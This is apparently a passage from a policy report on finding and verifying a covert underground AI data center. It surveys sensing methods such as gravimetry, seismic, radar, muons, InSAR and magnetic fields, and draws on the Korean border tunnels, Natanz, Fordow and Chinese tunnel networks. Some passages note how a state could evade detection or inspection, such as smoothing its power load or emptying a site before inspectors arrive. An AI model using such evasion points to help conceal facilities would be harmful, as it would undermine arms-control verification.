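Quantum gravity sensors use lasers to measure how clouds of very cold atoms fall. For *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) mounted one in a minivan and took readings every 2 metres along a 16-metre line in a small wood in Wuhan. They had noticed an underground entrance there and suspected an air-defence tunnel. An ordinary gravimeter had already shown an anomaly of about 0.15 mGal, the same as the ten halls would give.

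The gradiometer recorded a change of 414 E along the line and showed two dips that the gravimeter had not clearly separated. When the managers let the team in, the "tunnel" turned out to be a basement room and a water reservoir. The team had estimated the depth of the water at 1.81 metres, and the measured depth was 1.85 metres.

That result is impressive, but the roofs were only about half a metre underground. Readings from the two survey days differed by 14.6 E on average. The ten halls, 80 metres down, would produce about 17 E at the surface, so this instrument would barely detect them without many repeated readings. A light wind also rocked the van enough to interrupt the measurements.

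An earlier test, in England in 2022, had a similar limitation. Eurasia Review's *Could The Moon's Next Frontier Be Underground?* reports that a quantum gradiometer located a two-metre tunnel horizontally to within centimetres, but the testers already knew the tunnel was there. *After Shenzhen, Quantum Sensors Could Change Who Can Navigate*, also in Eurasia Review, objects that nobody has independently checked that experiment's working range or false-alarm rate. In *Can Traditional Terrestrial Applications of Gravity Gradiometry Rely Upon Quantum Technologies?*, Veryaskin and Tobar (2021) asked why three decades of research had not brought quantum gradiometers into practical use, when engineers had been building conventional ones since 1890. Zhang and colleagues answer only part of that question, because they compared their instrument with a conventional gravimeter, not a conventional gradiometer.

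Quantum gravimeters, which measure gravity itself, now work better while moving. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (2026) reports a stability of 0.67 mGal within a run and differences of 0.16 mGal between repeated runs, as well as a 450 km survey by road. Even 0.16 mGal is about 18 times the sphere's anomaly at an aircraft's height. On the ground, *Field-Deployable Hybrid Gravimetry* (2026) describes a survey of 24 km² of tropical terrain that used a quantum instrument in a shipping container to recalibrate portable spring gravimeters every day. The survey was accurate to thousandths of a milligal, although dense forest made it harder to fix the height of some stations by satellite.

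Press claims go much further. El Español's *China trabaja en un sensor cuántico que utiliza la gravedad* (2026) cites Chinese reports of a superconducting sensor that could find submarines by their gravity, though its range is still limited. A cavern should be easier to detect, since a submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces, but the article reports no test over a tunnel.

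Software might help by combining weak signals. The Cipher Brief's *Modeling the Earth with AI is Now a Strategic Intelligence Imperative* (2025), an opinion piece by Mark Munsell, proposes training one model on terrain, gravity, magnetic and spectral data so that it could "see" underground facilities. It reports no test of the idea. A more modest project, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures*, analyses existing seismic and gravity records together. The laboratory says that detection currently relies on "random tips and human intelligence".

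### Sending waves and currents into the ground

Seismic imaging works like an ultrasound scan. A surveyor sets off a small explosion or runs a vibrating plate, and sensors called geophones record the echoes. A cavity should return a strong echo because the boundary between rock and air reflects sound almost completely, but at 100 Hz, sound in solid rock has a wavelength of about 50 metres, which is much too long to outline a hall 8 metres high. Higher frequencies give a sharper picture but fade over a shorter distance.

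Natural cracks in the rock cause most of the difficulty in finding cavities. *Tunnel Detection*, an earlier JASON study (Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain, 1980), calculated that one clay-filled crack in weathered granite could reflect up to 90% of the sound energy that strikes it head-on. It recommended lowering sources and sensors into boreholes, below the worst of the weathering, and looking for the shadow that a tunnel casts between two holes. Inspectors would need access to the site to drill on both sides of a suspected hall.

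Ground-penetrating radar uses radio pulses instead of sound. Cracks reflect up to about 30% of these pulses, which is better than with sound, but wet rock absorbs radio waves quickly. In water-soaked Korean granite, Vesecky and colleagues expected a usable round trip of about 100 metres, so radar could reach a depth of 50 metres at most. The roofs of the ten halls would be out of range, at 76 metres down. In wet clay, radar often reaches only a few metres.

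Electrical surveys rely on the fact that air resists current. In the simplest version, a surveyor drives a current between two metal stakes and measures the voltage between two others. The line of stakes usually has to be about five times as long as the depth of interest, or 400 metres for this example. In electromagnetic induction, a coil or antenna sends in a low-frequency field, which fades over a distance known as the skin depth:

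$$\delta = 500\sqrt{\frac{R}{f}}$$

Here $\delta$ is in metres, $R$ is the rock's resistivity in ohm-metres and $f$ is the frequency in hertz. At 1 kHz, $\delta$ is 500 metres in dry granite with a resistivity of 1,000 ohm-metres and about 90 metres in chalk with a resistivity of 30 ohm-metres.

Mineral prospectors similarly told Happer and colleagues that, in their experience, they can find a cavity from about three times its diameter away. By that rule they could easily find the 67-metre-wide sphere, but not halls 8 metres high and 20 metres wide. A contractor, Advanced Power Technologies, claimed to do two or three times better. It detected a 2.5-metre mine tunnel 25 metres down in Alaska and a 5-metre tunnel 55 to 60 metres down in Texas, but it already knew where both tunnels were, and a later run in Texas looked less encouraging. Its method also needed detectors 4 metres apart over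 the whole area, or 62,500 positions per square kilometre, and groundwater interfered with the results. The JASON group rated induction "not promising".

A site full of equipment may be easier to detect with radio waves than an empty tunnel. Stolarczyk (1990), in *Clandestine Tunnel Detection*, explains that power cables, telephone lines and rails scatter the waves. A data center has far more metal than a smuggler's tunnel, though a working mine also has a lot.

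### Muons and sinking ground

Muons are particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. They lose energy as they pass through rock, so a detector under a cavity counts more of them than one under solid rock. In the 1960s the physicist Luis Alvarez placed detectors beneath the Second Pyramid at Giza and found no unknown chambers. Happer and colleagues dismissed muons as completely impractical for finding underground structures. Archaeologists have since used them to find a void in the Great Pyramid, but with detectors inside and right beside it. To find a hall 80 metres down, the detector would have to be in a deep borehole or a neighbouring tunnel.

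Satellite radar is the only method here that can cover a whole country. In interferometric radar (InSAR), a satellite images the same ground twice and an analyst compares the phase of the returning waves (the point each has reached in its cycle). If the ground sank between the two images, the phase shifts. For the European ERS-1 satellite, one full cycle corresponded to 28 millimetres of movement. CSIS's radar work at Pickaxe Mountain measured the strength of the reflections rather than their phase.

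Soft ground can sink by several centimetres over a new tunnel. Happer and colleagues describe a tunnel in clay at Willington Quay in England, 4.25 metres wide and 13.4 metres deep. The surface above it dropped by 2.2 centimetres after 23 days and 8 centimetres after 504 days. They argue that radar should detect such movement, but their only satellite example is an earthquake in California.

Hard rock moves much less. If the rock around the ten halls settled by an assumed 0.5% of their volume, and the loss spread over 14 hectares at the surface, the ground would sink by about 6 millimetres. Repeated images might show that on bare rock, but probably not under trees. Groundwater pumping, mining and slow landslides also move the ground by millimetres or more. The method cannot detect an old mine or bunker that stopped settling before the first image.

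| Method | Depth or distance | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gravimeter | A large cavern at 80 m, from directly above | Soil pockets, natural caves, height errors |
| Gravity gradiometer | A large cavern from about 100 m up | Slopes, objects near the surface |
| Seismic imaging | About 100 m | Cracks and faults |
| Resistivity and induction | About 3 cavity diameters | Groundwater, clay, buried metal |
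| Ground-penetrating radar | 50 m in wet granite at best | Cracks, boulders |
| Muons | Detector below or beside the cavity | Natural variation in rock density |
| InSAR | From orbit, while the ground is still moving | Pumping, mining, landslides |
| Listening for machinery | 200–600 m in rock, 20–60 m in soil | Any other machinery |
| Magnetic fields | About 1 km | Power lines, lightning |

### The tunnels under the Korean border

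The longest field test of these methods began in 1974, when South Korea discovered that North Korea was digging infiltration tunnels under the demilitarized zone. Every tunnel had to cross a known line and come up on ground the searchers controlled, an advantage that nobody looking for an undeclared data center would have.

A patrol found the first tunnel, only half a metre down, after noticing a strip of odd vegetation and steam rising from the soil. The second was much deeper. Troops felt tremors in November 1973, and photographs, defectors and then seismic listening narrowed down the area. According to Vesecky and colleagues, drillers planned 69 holes, each 100 metres deep, along a 225-metre strip, and broke into the tunnel in December 1974 with 44 holes finished. But according to the U.S. Army, all 69 holes missed, and American crews hit the void in March 1975 at 155 feet (47 metres).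 The holes were little more than 3 metres apart, and at that spacing the whole 250 km border would need about 76,000.

An underground explosion in June 1978, apparently from a faulty charge left by the diggers, revealed the third tunnel, but engineers did not reach it until October. The fourth, which South Korea exposed in March 1990, measured 2 metres by 2 metres and lay 145 metres underground, according to Korean War Educator's *First Tunnel*.

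Four tunnels were found in 16 years, with hundreds of people searching. Happer and colleagues credit most of these finds to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck, and say the instruments mainly helped to locate tunnels that somebody had already reported. Defectors said about a dozen tunnels were complete by the 1970s. The National Interest's *North Korea's Most Lethal Weapon Isn't Nuclear Weapons (It's Underground Tunnels)* gives a common estimate of 16 to 20 still undiscovered, and quotes a South Korean white paper that calls it "almost impossible" to detect a two-metre tunnel hundreds of metres down. Nobody can check the estimate, and some of those tunnels may not exist.

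The instruments also produced false alarms. In a telegram to London, the British defence attaché in Seoul reported that diggers had reached cavities under six suspicious boreholes and found natural rock formations. The South Koreans remained convinced that a tunnel was nearby, while the Americans seemed sceptical.

A data center's halls are a much larger target. The second tunnel, at a depth of 50 metres, would lower gravity at the surface by only 0.003 mGal, about a fiftieth of what the ten halls would. Boreholes 15 metres apart would also be certain to hit a hall 20 metres wide. The Korean record is therefore weak evidence that surveyors standing above a suspected cavern could not confirm it, but much stronger evidence that instruments alone would not find the right mountain. Under an agreement, confirming a cavern this way would depend on whether inspectors may bring instruments.

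### What a running data center adds

Activity inside a facility also produces sound, vibration and electromagnetic signals. Duckworth's *Counter Underground Facilities* describes a prototype network of ground sensors that uses them. In a data center, the steadiest sources would be transformers and pumps. A transformer's core changes shape slightly twice in every cycle of the current, so it hums at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid and 120 Hz on a 60 Hz one. A typical pump turns about 25 times a second.

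For vibration that spreads evenly through rock, Happer and colleagues estimate the speed of the ground's movement as

$$A \approx 2.5\left(\frac{100}{d}\right)\sqrt{P_v}$$

in micrometres per second, where $d$ is the distance in metres and $P_v$ the vibrational power in watts that enters the rock. Absorption reduces it further. If a pump passes just one milliwatt into the rock, the ground 100 metres away moves at about 0.08 micrometres per second, some 25 times a geophone's own noise in a 1 Hz band. At 500 metres the ratio is 5 or less, but a pump that runs day and night lets the analyst average for hours. Three or more geophones can then locate it roughly.

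Liquid cooling for the example data center would need about 1 MW of pumping power, if the water warms by 10 K and the pumps work against 3 bar. Sensors 50 metres above a tunnel-boring machine of the same power clearly picked up its vibrations, but the machine was grinding directly into the rock, while pumps usually stand on mounts that absorb much of their vibration. Lasers can measure vibration from further away, and in one test a laser detected generators from the vibration of their exhaust stack. When a laser was aimed at bare ground, its readings were 30 to 60 decibels noisier than a geophone's, and Happer and colleagues thought the method impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometre.

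Magnetic fields pass through rock more easily. At 50 Hz the skin depth in dry granite is over 2 km, so 80 metres of overburden absorbs very little of the field. The range is limited because a machine's field falls with the cube of the distance and has to be distinguished from background fields produced by lightning and the grid. Happer and colleagues had no good figures for the fields of ordinary commercial machinery, so they suggested starting by measuring those. More sensitive magnetometers won't remove the background. War on the Rocks' *Quantum's Quietest Branch* makes a similar point about a widely reported claim that a quantum sensor had detected an airman's heartbeat from far away, noting that real measurements of that kind are made centimetres from the body, in shielded rooms.

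A supply cable is easier to detect than a machine because its field falls more slowly with distance. Developers told Happer and colleagues that airborne sensors could detect power lines up to 40 km away and up to 100 metres underground, using the small imbalance between the currents in the conductors. If 1% of the example's 440 amperes were unbalanced, the field 100 metres from the cable would be about 9 nanotesla, more than 100,000 times the noise level the developers gave for their sensor. An airborne survey could follow a buried cable through an empty valley to a mountainside, but near a town or a factory, the fields of other power lines would mask the cable's field.

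Hum, vibration and magnetic fields show that a site has heavy machinery, but so do those from a mine or a hydropower cavern. A training run's power draw has a more specific pattern, and the magnetic field around the supply cable rises and falls with it. A sensor beside the cable could record this pattern without access to the site's electricity meter, as long as the operator hasn't smoothed the load. The cable has to cross land outside the base, so inspectors might be able to take the reading from beyond the fence.

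## Learning from the discovery of Natanz and Fordow

Inspectors must know where a data center is before they can put a sensor beside its supply cable. Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow are the best-known cases of foreign governments finding secret underground halls. Both plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A state can use the same machines to make reactor fuel, which needs a low share of uranium-235, or bomb material, which needs a very high one.

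| Event | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Under way by about the end of 2001 (inferred) | Work on the site in 2002–2004 and again from 2006; Iran dates the plant itself to late 2007 (disputed) |
| Foreign intelligence suspects the site | By about the end of 2001 | "Several years" before September 2009 |
| The IAEA learns of it | Mid-2002, from the United States | 21 September 2009, from Iran |
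| The public learns of it | 14 August 2002 | 25 September 2009 |
| First operation | Pilot plant October 2003, main plant February 2007 | End of 2011 |

### Who found Natanz

People usually credit an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, with exposing Natanz. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the group's spokesman told a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002 that Iran was building "top secret" nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, using front companies as cover.

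The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis argues in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) that the United States found the plant before the NCRI, an Iranian exile group, did. He relies mainly on a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had spent about a year gathering evidence for their suspicions from reconnaissance photographs and information about Iran's purchases. The IAEA received the exact coordinates around the middle of 2002, and a handful of its staff began studying commercial satellite images. The exiles described Natanz as a fuel production plant, which Lewis takes as a sign that they were repeating information leaked to them.

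The leak is the weakest part of this account, because Lewis names no source for it. American officials also had a reason to deny that the exiles had surprised them, and George Tenet, the CIA director in 2002, did deny it in 2004. But the IAEA's director confirmed when his agency had received the information, and his statement is harder to dismiss. An analyst from the Institute for Science and International Security likewise said, in remarks published by the Washington Institute, that intelligence agencies had known of some secret Iranian sites long before August 2002.

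A human source may have given the analysts their reason to look. Lewis cites a 2006 book in which the journalist Ron Suskind writes that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner in the 1990s. Tinner belonged to the network that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan used to sell centrifuge technology, so he could identify its customers. If Suskind is right, the United States could have known that Iran was buying centrifuges before it knew where Iran would install them.

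Natanz was also fairly easy to photograph because its builders dug two enormous pits from the surface and covered the halls afterwards. A hall mined through a tunnel would never be exposed in that way. When images of the half-hidden structures appeared on American television in December 2002, a State Department spokesman said that Iran clearly meant to "harden and bury" the plant, according to the Acronym Institute.

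None of these accounts gives a date for the first digging, but Hibbs's timing implies that it was visible by about the end of 2001. The pilot plant first ran in October 2003, according to the IAEA (2010), and the main plant started in February 2007. Other governments therefore had 14 months' public warning of the pilot plant and four and a half years' warning of the main plant.

### How much anyone knew about Fordow

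Once inspectors were visiting Natanz, Iran could not easily make weapons-grade uranium there unnoticed. An official explains in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that a second secret plant was Iran's obvious next option, so American and allied intelligence services went looking for one. They found it on a military base, inside a mountain near Qom.

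Officials gave slightly different accounts of when they became sure. At the briefing, one said that the United States had known about the site for several years and had information about its purpose "from the very beginning". The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says it had high confidence only in early 2009, when Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges. Both accounts could be true if an early report identified the purpose and proof came later, but governments also have an interest in claiming that they knew early.

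Photographs alone would not have identified the plant. On the day of the announcement, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009) showed two candidates, both tunnels inside military compounds. Experienced analysts who knew the nearest city and had good commercial images still could not tell which was the plant. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) quotes one of them as saying that Iran's military had "hundreds" of such tunnels.

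IAEA inspectors entered Fordow on 26 October 2009, five weeks after Iran's letter. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 linked groups but no centrifuges yet. Mounting pads, pipes, tanks and cables were in place, and a separate building held transformers and water chillers. The layout matched Iran's design documents and the detailed information from other states. A satellite can't photograph pipework inside a mountain, so those states probably had an informant, stolen documents or intercepted messages.

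It is still unclear why Iran revealed the plant. The officials at the briefing believed Iran had learned that its secret was out, but the answer given in the government's own question-and-answer sheet is "We do not know." Common Dreams (2009) uses that line to challenge the official explanation, and suggests that Iran thought an American attack was less likely than it had been in 2007. The official explanation is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

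The plant's purpose is also disputed. Iran called it a backup in case Natanz was bombed. American officials said that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power reactor but enough for roughly one bomb a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* agreed that the plant was far too small for commercial use, but argued that it was also too small to help a weapons programme much. It suggested that the plant would make more sense as a backup or as one of several secret plants.

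The officials said they waited because early in construction such a site "could have multiple uses", so they held back until the building work matched the intent. That approach would work less well for a hidden AI cluster, because the pads and pipes in a centrifuge hall reveal its purpose long before the machines arrive, while the most revealing equipment in an underground data center is installed last. Once its racks were running, the 100 MW example could finish a training run of $10^{25}$ operations in four days, though one of $10^{27}$ would take 14 months. A government that waited for proof might still stop the larger run but would probably be too late to stop the smaller one.

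### When Iran had to report the plant

Every state with a full IAEA inspection agreement also accepts detailed rules for carrying it out. One of these, Code 3.1, sets the deadline for reporting a new nuclear facility. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the original and modified versions of this rule. The original normally required states to submit design information at least 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. The modified version requires it as soon as the state decides to build the facility or authorises its construction.

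Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 and announced in March 2007 that it would return to the original. It said construction of the Fordow plant had started in the second half of 2007, after that announcement, and that operation would begin in 2011. The letter of September 2009 was early under the 180-day rule, given those dates. The head of Iran's nuclear programme said Iran could have waited another year to disclose the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*.

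The IAEA rejected this because a state can't abandon the modified code on its own. In the agency's view, the duty still applied, so Iran broke it by staying silent until September 2009, even if Iran's dates were right. The United States added that work had begun before March 2007, when the modified code was undisputedly in force, which would put Iran in breach even if it was right about the code.

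The evidence suggests that work on the Fordow enrichment plant began earlier than Iran admits, though most of it is ambiguous. The IAEA had commercial images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and other states said design work began in 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) saw renewed building in an image of 17 June 2007, but warned that the tunnel entrances in earlier images might predate any plan to enrich uranium there. Iran said much the same, describing Fordow as one of several shelters it had prepared for various organisations.

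Paper records can resolve this but photographs can't, because the modified code depends on when officials made a decision. FDD (2019), a Washington policy group, argues that Iran's captured nuclear archive proves the 2007 date false. FDD is a strong critic of Iran's government, but documents of this kind are better evidence of the date than photographs.

Under the older rule, Iran may not yet have had to report the Natanz pilot plant in August 2002, even though it was trying to hide it. Iran had not yet accepted the modified code, and the plant was still 14 months from running.

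An AI agreement would face the same choice. If a state had to declare a site only 180 days before the first accelerator runs, it could excavate the entire site and install the power and cooling before telling anyone. Requiring a declaration as soon as the state decides to build would give much more warning, but a state converting an old bunker could claim that it had decided only recently. Deadlines tied to something outsiders can check, such as the order for a high-voltage transformer, would be harder to dispute.

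### Fordow and the 100 MW example

The load of a centrifuge hall follows from how much enrichment it does. Engineers measure this in separative work units (SWU), and the average load in kilowatts is

$$P = \frac{N s e}{8760}$$

where $N$ is the number of centrifuges, $s$ the SWU each performs in a year, $e$ the energy per SWU in kilowatt-hours and 8,760 the number of hours in a year. Arms Control Wonk (2006) divided a yearly output of 30 tonnes of 3.5% enriched uranium among 48,000 Iranian machines and arrived at 2.3 SWU each. Modern commercial plants use roughly 50 kWh per SWU. At that rate, 3,000 centrifuges would draw only 39 kW.

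That figure is probably too low, because the IR-1, the model Iran planned to install, is an old and inefficient design, and the hall also needs pumps, lighting and cooling. Multiplying it by ten to allow for this gives a load of about 0.4 MW. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a published estimate by the researcher Scott Kemp that is consistent with this, in which a small centrifuge plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

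In the table, the floor area, truckloads and staff for Fordow are rough assumptions.

| | Fordow with about 3,000 IR-1s | The 100 MW example |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 3,000–6,000 m², at 1–2 m² per centrifuge | About 20,000 m² |
| Electrical load | 0.04–0.4 MW | 100 MW |
| Heat | 0.04–0.4 MW | 100 MW |
| Equipment deliveries | About 60 truckloads of centrifuges at 50 per truck, plus pipes and tanks | About 100 truckloads of racks, plus a few hundred of other equipment |
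| Staff on site | Tens | Tens to a few hundred (assumed) |
| Outside connections | Local power line or one generator, some cooling water, uranium shipments, workshops at Natanz | High-voltage line or power plant, river water or very large air openings, probably a data link |
| Material traces | Uranium particles on surfaces | Nothing comparable |

The 100 MW example draws between 250 and 2,500 times as much power as Fordow. If Fordow released 0.4 MW as air 15 K warmer than its surroundings, it would need about 2 m² of exhaust opening, the size of one large doorway. At the lowest estimate, 40 kW, it might not need any opening, because the surrounding rock could absorb the heat. After a year of running, absorbing 40 kW would take about 6,700 m² of rock wall 20 K warmer than the rock behind it, which is roughly the combined area of the halls' floors and ceilings. The 100 MW example would need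 17 km² of rock wall.

Heat and electricity are therefore unlikely to have played much part in finding Fordow, so its discovery is little evidence of how well heat or electricity sensors would work. Such sensors would have far more to detect at the example site. A computing site that drew no more power than Fordow would hold about 280 H100s. It would take nearly three years to reach $10^{25}$ operations, although it could exceed the strictest proposed cap of $10^{24}$ in three and a half months.

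The two sites are much closer in floor area and truckloads, which differ by a factor of perhaps three to seven. Spoil heaps and delivery traffic would therefore make the AI site only modestly easier to find than the other. Staff numbers would help even less, particularly if the researchers who designed the training run worked remotely from an ordinary office.

Inspectors inside an enrichment hall can wipe surfaces with cloth swabs to collect the microscopic particles of uranium that enrichment leaves on floors and equipment. A laboratory can then measure how far the plant has enriched its uranium. Samples taken at Natanz up to August 2009 contained particles with as much as 4.4% uranium-235, consistent with Iran's declared limit of 5%. In 2010 the IAEA concluded from such samples and other checks that the main plant had run as declared since it started. Swabs would have picked up less at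 Fordow in October 2009 because Iran had not yet brought in any uranium, though equipment from Natanz could have carried some particles there.

A training run leaves files, which staff can copy elsewhere and erase. An inspector in an emptied hall might recognise the marks of racks and coolant pipes, but swabbing the floor would not show whether the chips had trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather. If the chips were still there, secure records inside them might help, if the manufacturer had built them to keep such records. Five weeks passed between Iran's letter and the first inspection of Fordow. In that time, a state could remove 1,000 racks at three truckloads a day.

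Swabs taken outside the fence help very little. Habib notes in *Science & Global Security* that centrifuge plants emit almost no particles, which is one reason they suit secret programmes. Fordow was harder to assess remotely than Natanz, but an inspector with access could establish much more about its past than a remote observer could.

### After the bombs fell

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA later described the underground plant at Natanz as severely damaged and counted Fordow among the affected sites. Iranian officials said the damage at both had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

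A second war began on 28 February 2026. Malay Mail's *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (2026) reports that, within days, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz but no further damage to the plant itself. Iran told the IAEA of more attacks at Natanz on 12 and 21 March. It is less clear whether Fordow was hit again. The IAEA's account of the 2026 attacks doesn't mention it, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) says that strikes hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan again.

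Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Between the start of the 2026 war and mid-November, inspectors saw only the Bushehr power station. They could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was, or how many centrifuges the country had. Iran says it will not let them into the bombed sites until the war is definitely over, and a deputy foreign minister suggested that the request for access was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked.

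Satellites can only partly replace inspections. In October the head of the IAEA said that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged facilities. Yet in February it had noticed activity at Natanz and Fordow that it could not explain without entering the sites, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The US State Department has offered a $20 million reward and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that it hopes to learn a good deal from informants.

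Depth did not protect either plant once its location was public. It made the halls harder to reach, but an attacker can also hit entrances, transformers and water pipes. A 100 MW cluster is more vulnerable to this than a centrifuge hall, because it stops as soon as somebody cuts its high-voltage line, which no small generator can replace. Depth may still deter some attacks. By late November 2026, American forces had not struck Pickaxe Mountain, although its location was public.

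Rock also keeps the interior hidden after an attack, and the bombing ended the inspections that had made Natanz and Fordow two of the most closely watched buildings in Iran. Inspectors still can't locate the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 had also been attacked. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency can't check this claim and doesn't know whether the plant contains nuclear material.

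### What two discoveries can't reveal

It is tempting to conclude from Natanz and Fordow that secret underground plants get found. But a plant that nobody found would not be on the list. If each hidden site has a chance $p$ of discovery and outsiders have found $k$ of them, the best simple estimate of the total is

$$n = \frac{k}{p}$$

If the chance $p$ of finding each site was 90%, Natanz and Fordow were probably the only two. If $p was 20%, there were about ten sites in total. The two discoveries are consistent with either value, so we can't estimate $p$ from them.

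Two independent searches could provide an estimate of how many sites remain undiscovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one intelligence service finds four sites, another finds three, and two sites are on both lists. The second service found half of the first one's sites, so it probably finds about half of all sites. Its three sites therefore suggest a total of about six. The two lists contain five different sites, so one is probably still missing.

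This is why it matters who discovered Natanz. If the exiles found it on their own, two separate searches found the same site, which is mildly encouraging, but if Lewis is right about the leak, there was only one search. Fordow doesn't provide two independent searches, because the American, British and French services pooled their information. Even independent services would tend to miss the same well-hidden sites, so the method usually underestimates the total.

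The time to discovery has a similar bias. Natanz and Fordow were discovered before they operated, but any site that is still secret has no discovery date to include in the average. The two known plants may also have been unusually easy to find. Natanz had open pits and, if Suskind is right, an informant in its supplier network. Fordow belonged to a programme that several governments were already watching. A state that stockpiled chips before an agreement and put them in an old mine would reveal much less through digging or purchases, though a 100 MW site would still have to draw power and release heat.

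Captured archives are a better check, because a government's own files list its sites, including those unknown to outsiders. Without such files, finding one site can reasonably make an inspector more worried about others. At meetings in October 2009, the IAEA told Iranian officials that the declaration of Fordow had reduced its confidence that no other plants were under construction. Iran replied that there were none. In June 2026 the agency wrote that it still could not give credible assurance of this, and would not be able to until Iran accepted broader inspections.

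## Judging how much a state can dig

Even when nobody knows how many secret sites remain, an analyst can assess what a state is able to build. North Korea, China and Iran have all dug military tunnels on an enormous scale, but this is direct evidence only that they can dig. To hide an AI cluster underground, a state would also have to keep the location secret, supply power and cooling without interruption, and obtain the chips, all of which are separate capacities.

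### Counting North Korea's underground sites

Commercial satellite images show about 2,500 places in North Korea that look like underground facilities. Other estimates go as high as 14,000, but much of the difference comes from including civilian bomb shelters and covered bunkers that are barely underground. Neither number measures capacity well, because a short artillery tunnel counts the same as a complex the size of a factory.

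Estimates for particular kinds of site are firmer. CSIS puts the number of North Korean missile operating bases at about 15 to 20, based partly on interviews with defectors and with officials in several countries. One of these bases, Kal-gol, has ten underground facilities of various sizes, according to CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea*. Defectors were also the main source for a US Army map of tunnels where the country's leaders could shelter or escape, according to a South Korean military journal cited in OODA Loop's *US has mapped North Korean underground escape facilities* (2015). Defectors may know exactly where a tunnel is, but they can describe only the parts they saw, as they were when they left.

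Outsiders have found it easier to locate underground sites than to learn what they contain. In late 2017, American intelligence reportedly believed that North Korea kept all its nuclear warheads at one such site, Yongdok-tong. The site's location is public, but CSIS still treats its role as an open question. When American inspectors entered a suspected nuclear site at Kumchang-ri in 1999, they found empty tunnels.

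Size estimates usually rest on assumptions about the interior. The Korea Daily's *North Korea Expands Underground Missile Sites Placed Close to China* describes a base at Yongjo-ri with six tunnels for missiles and six for people. With five or six compartments in each missile tunnel, the base could hold 30 to 36 missiles. If each compartment measured 25 by 6 by 6 metres, 36 of them would total about 32,000 m³, a fifth of the room volume in the 100 MW example. North Korea has dug many such bases, so it could clearly dig enough space for the example.

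### The dispute over China's missile tunnels

China's missile force keeps weapons in a tunnel network known as the Underground Great Wall. In 2011, Georgetown University students led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, published a three-year study of it. They estimated that 3,000 miles (4,800 km) of tunnel might hide up to 3,000 nuclear warheads, according to *China's Nuke Arsenal May Be Bigger Than We Thought* (2011). Their sources ranged from a 400-page Chinese military manual to blogs and a fictionalised television show. Space War's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* quotes an American official as saying that the study had not changed the government's assessment.

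Specialists mostly disputed the figure of 3,000 warheads. Kristensen, in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, called it wrong by a factor of ten, and Arms Control Wonk (2011) argued that China didn't have enough plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China’s Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* supports the plutonium argument, estimating a stock of 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6. It assumes that China used about 5 kg in each plutonium test device, and at that amount 3,000 warheads would need 15 tonnes. China has added 60 to 100 warheads a year since 2022, according to estimates that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites, but even at the higher rate, adding 2,000 would take 20 years.

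A country can also have good reasons to dig far more tunnel than it needs to hold its missiles. Hui Zhang argues in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that the tunnels protect a few hundred weapons from a first strike. The Carnegie Endowment found it believable that China would dig 3,000 miles of tunnel for a small force. In the late 1970s, the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that an attacker would not know which shelters to hit.

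The length of the tunnels received much less scrutiny. In *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, Kulacki (2011) explained that he was commenting only on the warheads, because his organisation had expertise in that area. The 4,800 km figure has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted, but even a large error would not change the conclusion about digging. With an assumed cross-section of 25 m², the network would have a volume of 120 million m³, about 750 times that of the rooms in the example. If Karber's team overestimated the length a hundredfold, the network would still have more than seven times the volume of the rooms.

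The critics estimated the arsenal from the scarce supply of plutonium rather than from the plentiful tunnel space. An analyst can use the same method to estimate a state's hidden computing from its chips and spare electricity.

### The 816 plant

China also tried to put a large heat source inside a mountain. In 1966, Beijing decided to back up its plutonium-producing reactor at Jiuquan, in the north-west, with an underground copy near Fuling, in what is now Chongqing municipality. The reactor at Plant 816, as the site was called, was to produce 600 MW of heat and generate 100 MW of electricity from it. Even if all the electricity left the site, the plant would have had to get rid of 500 MW of heat, five times as much as in the 100 MW example.

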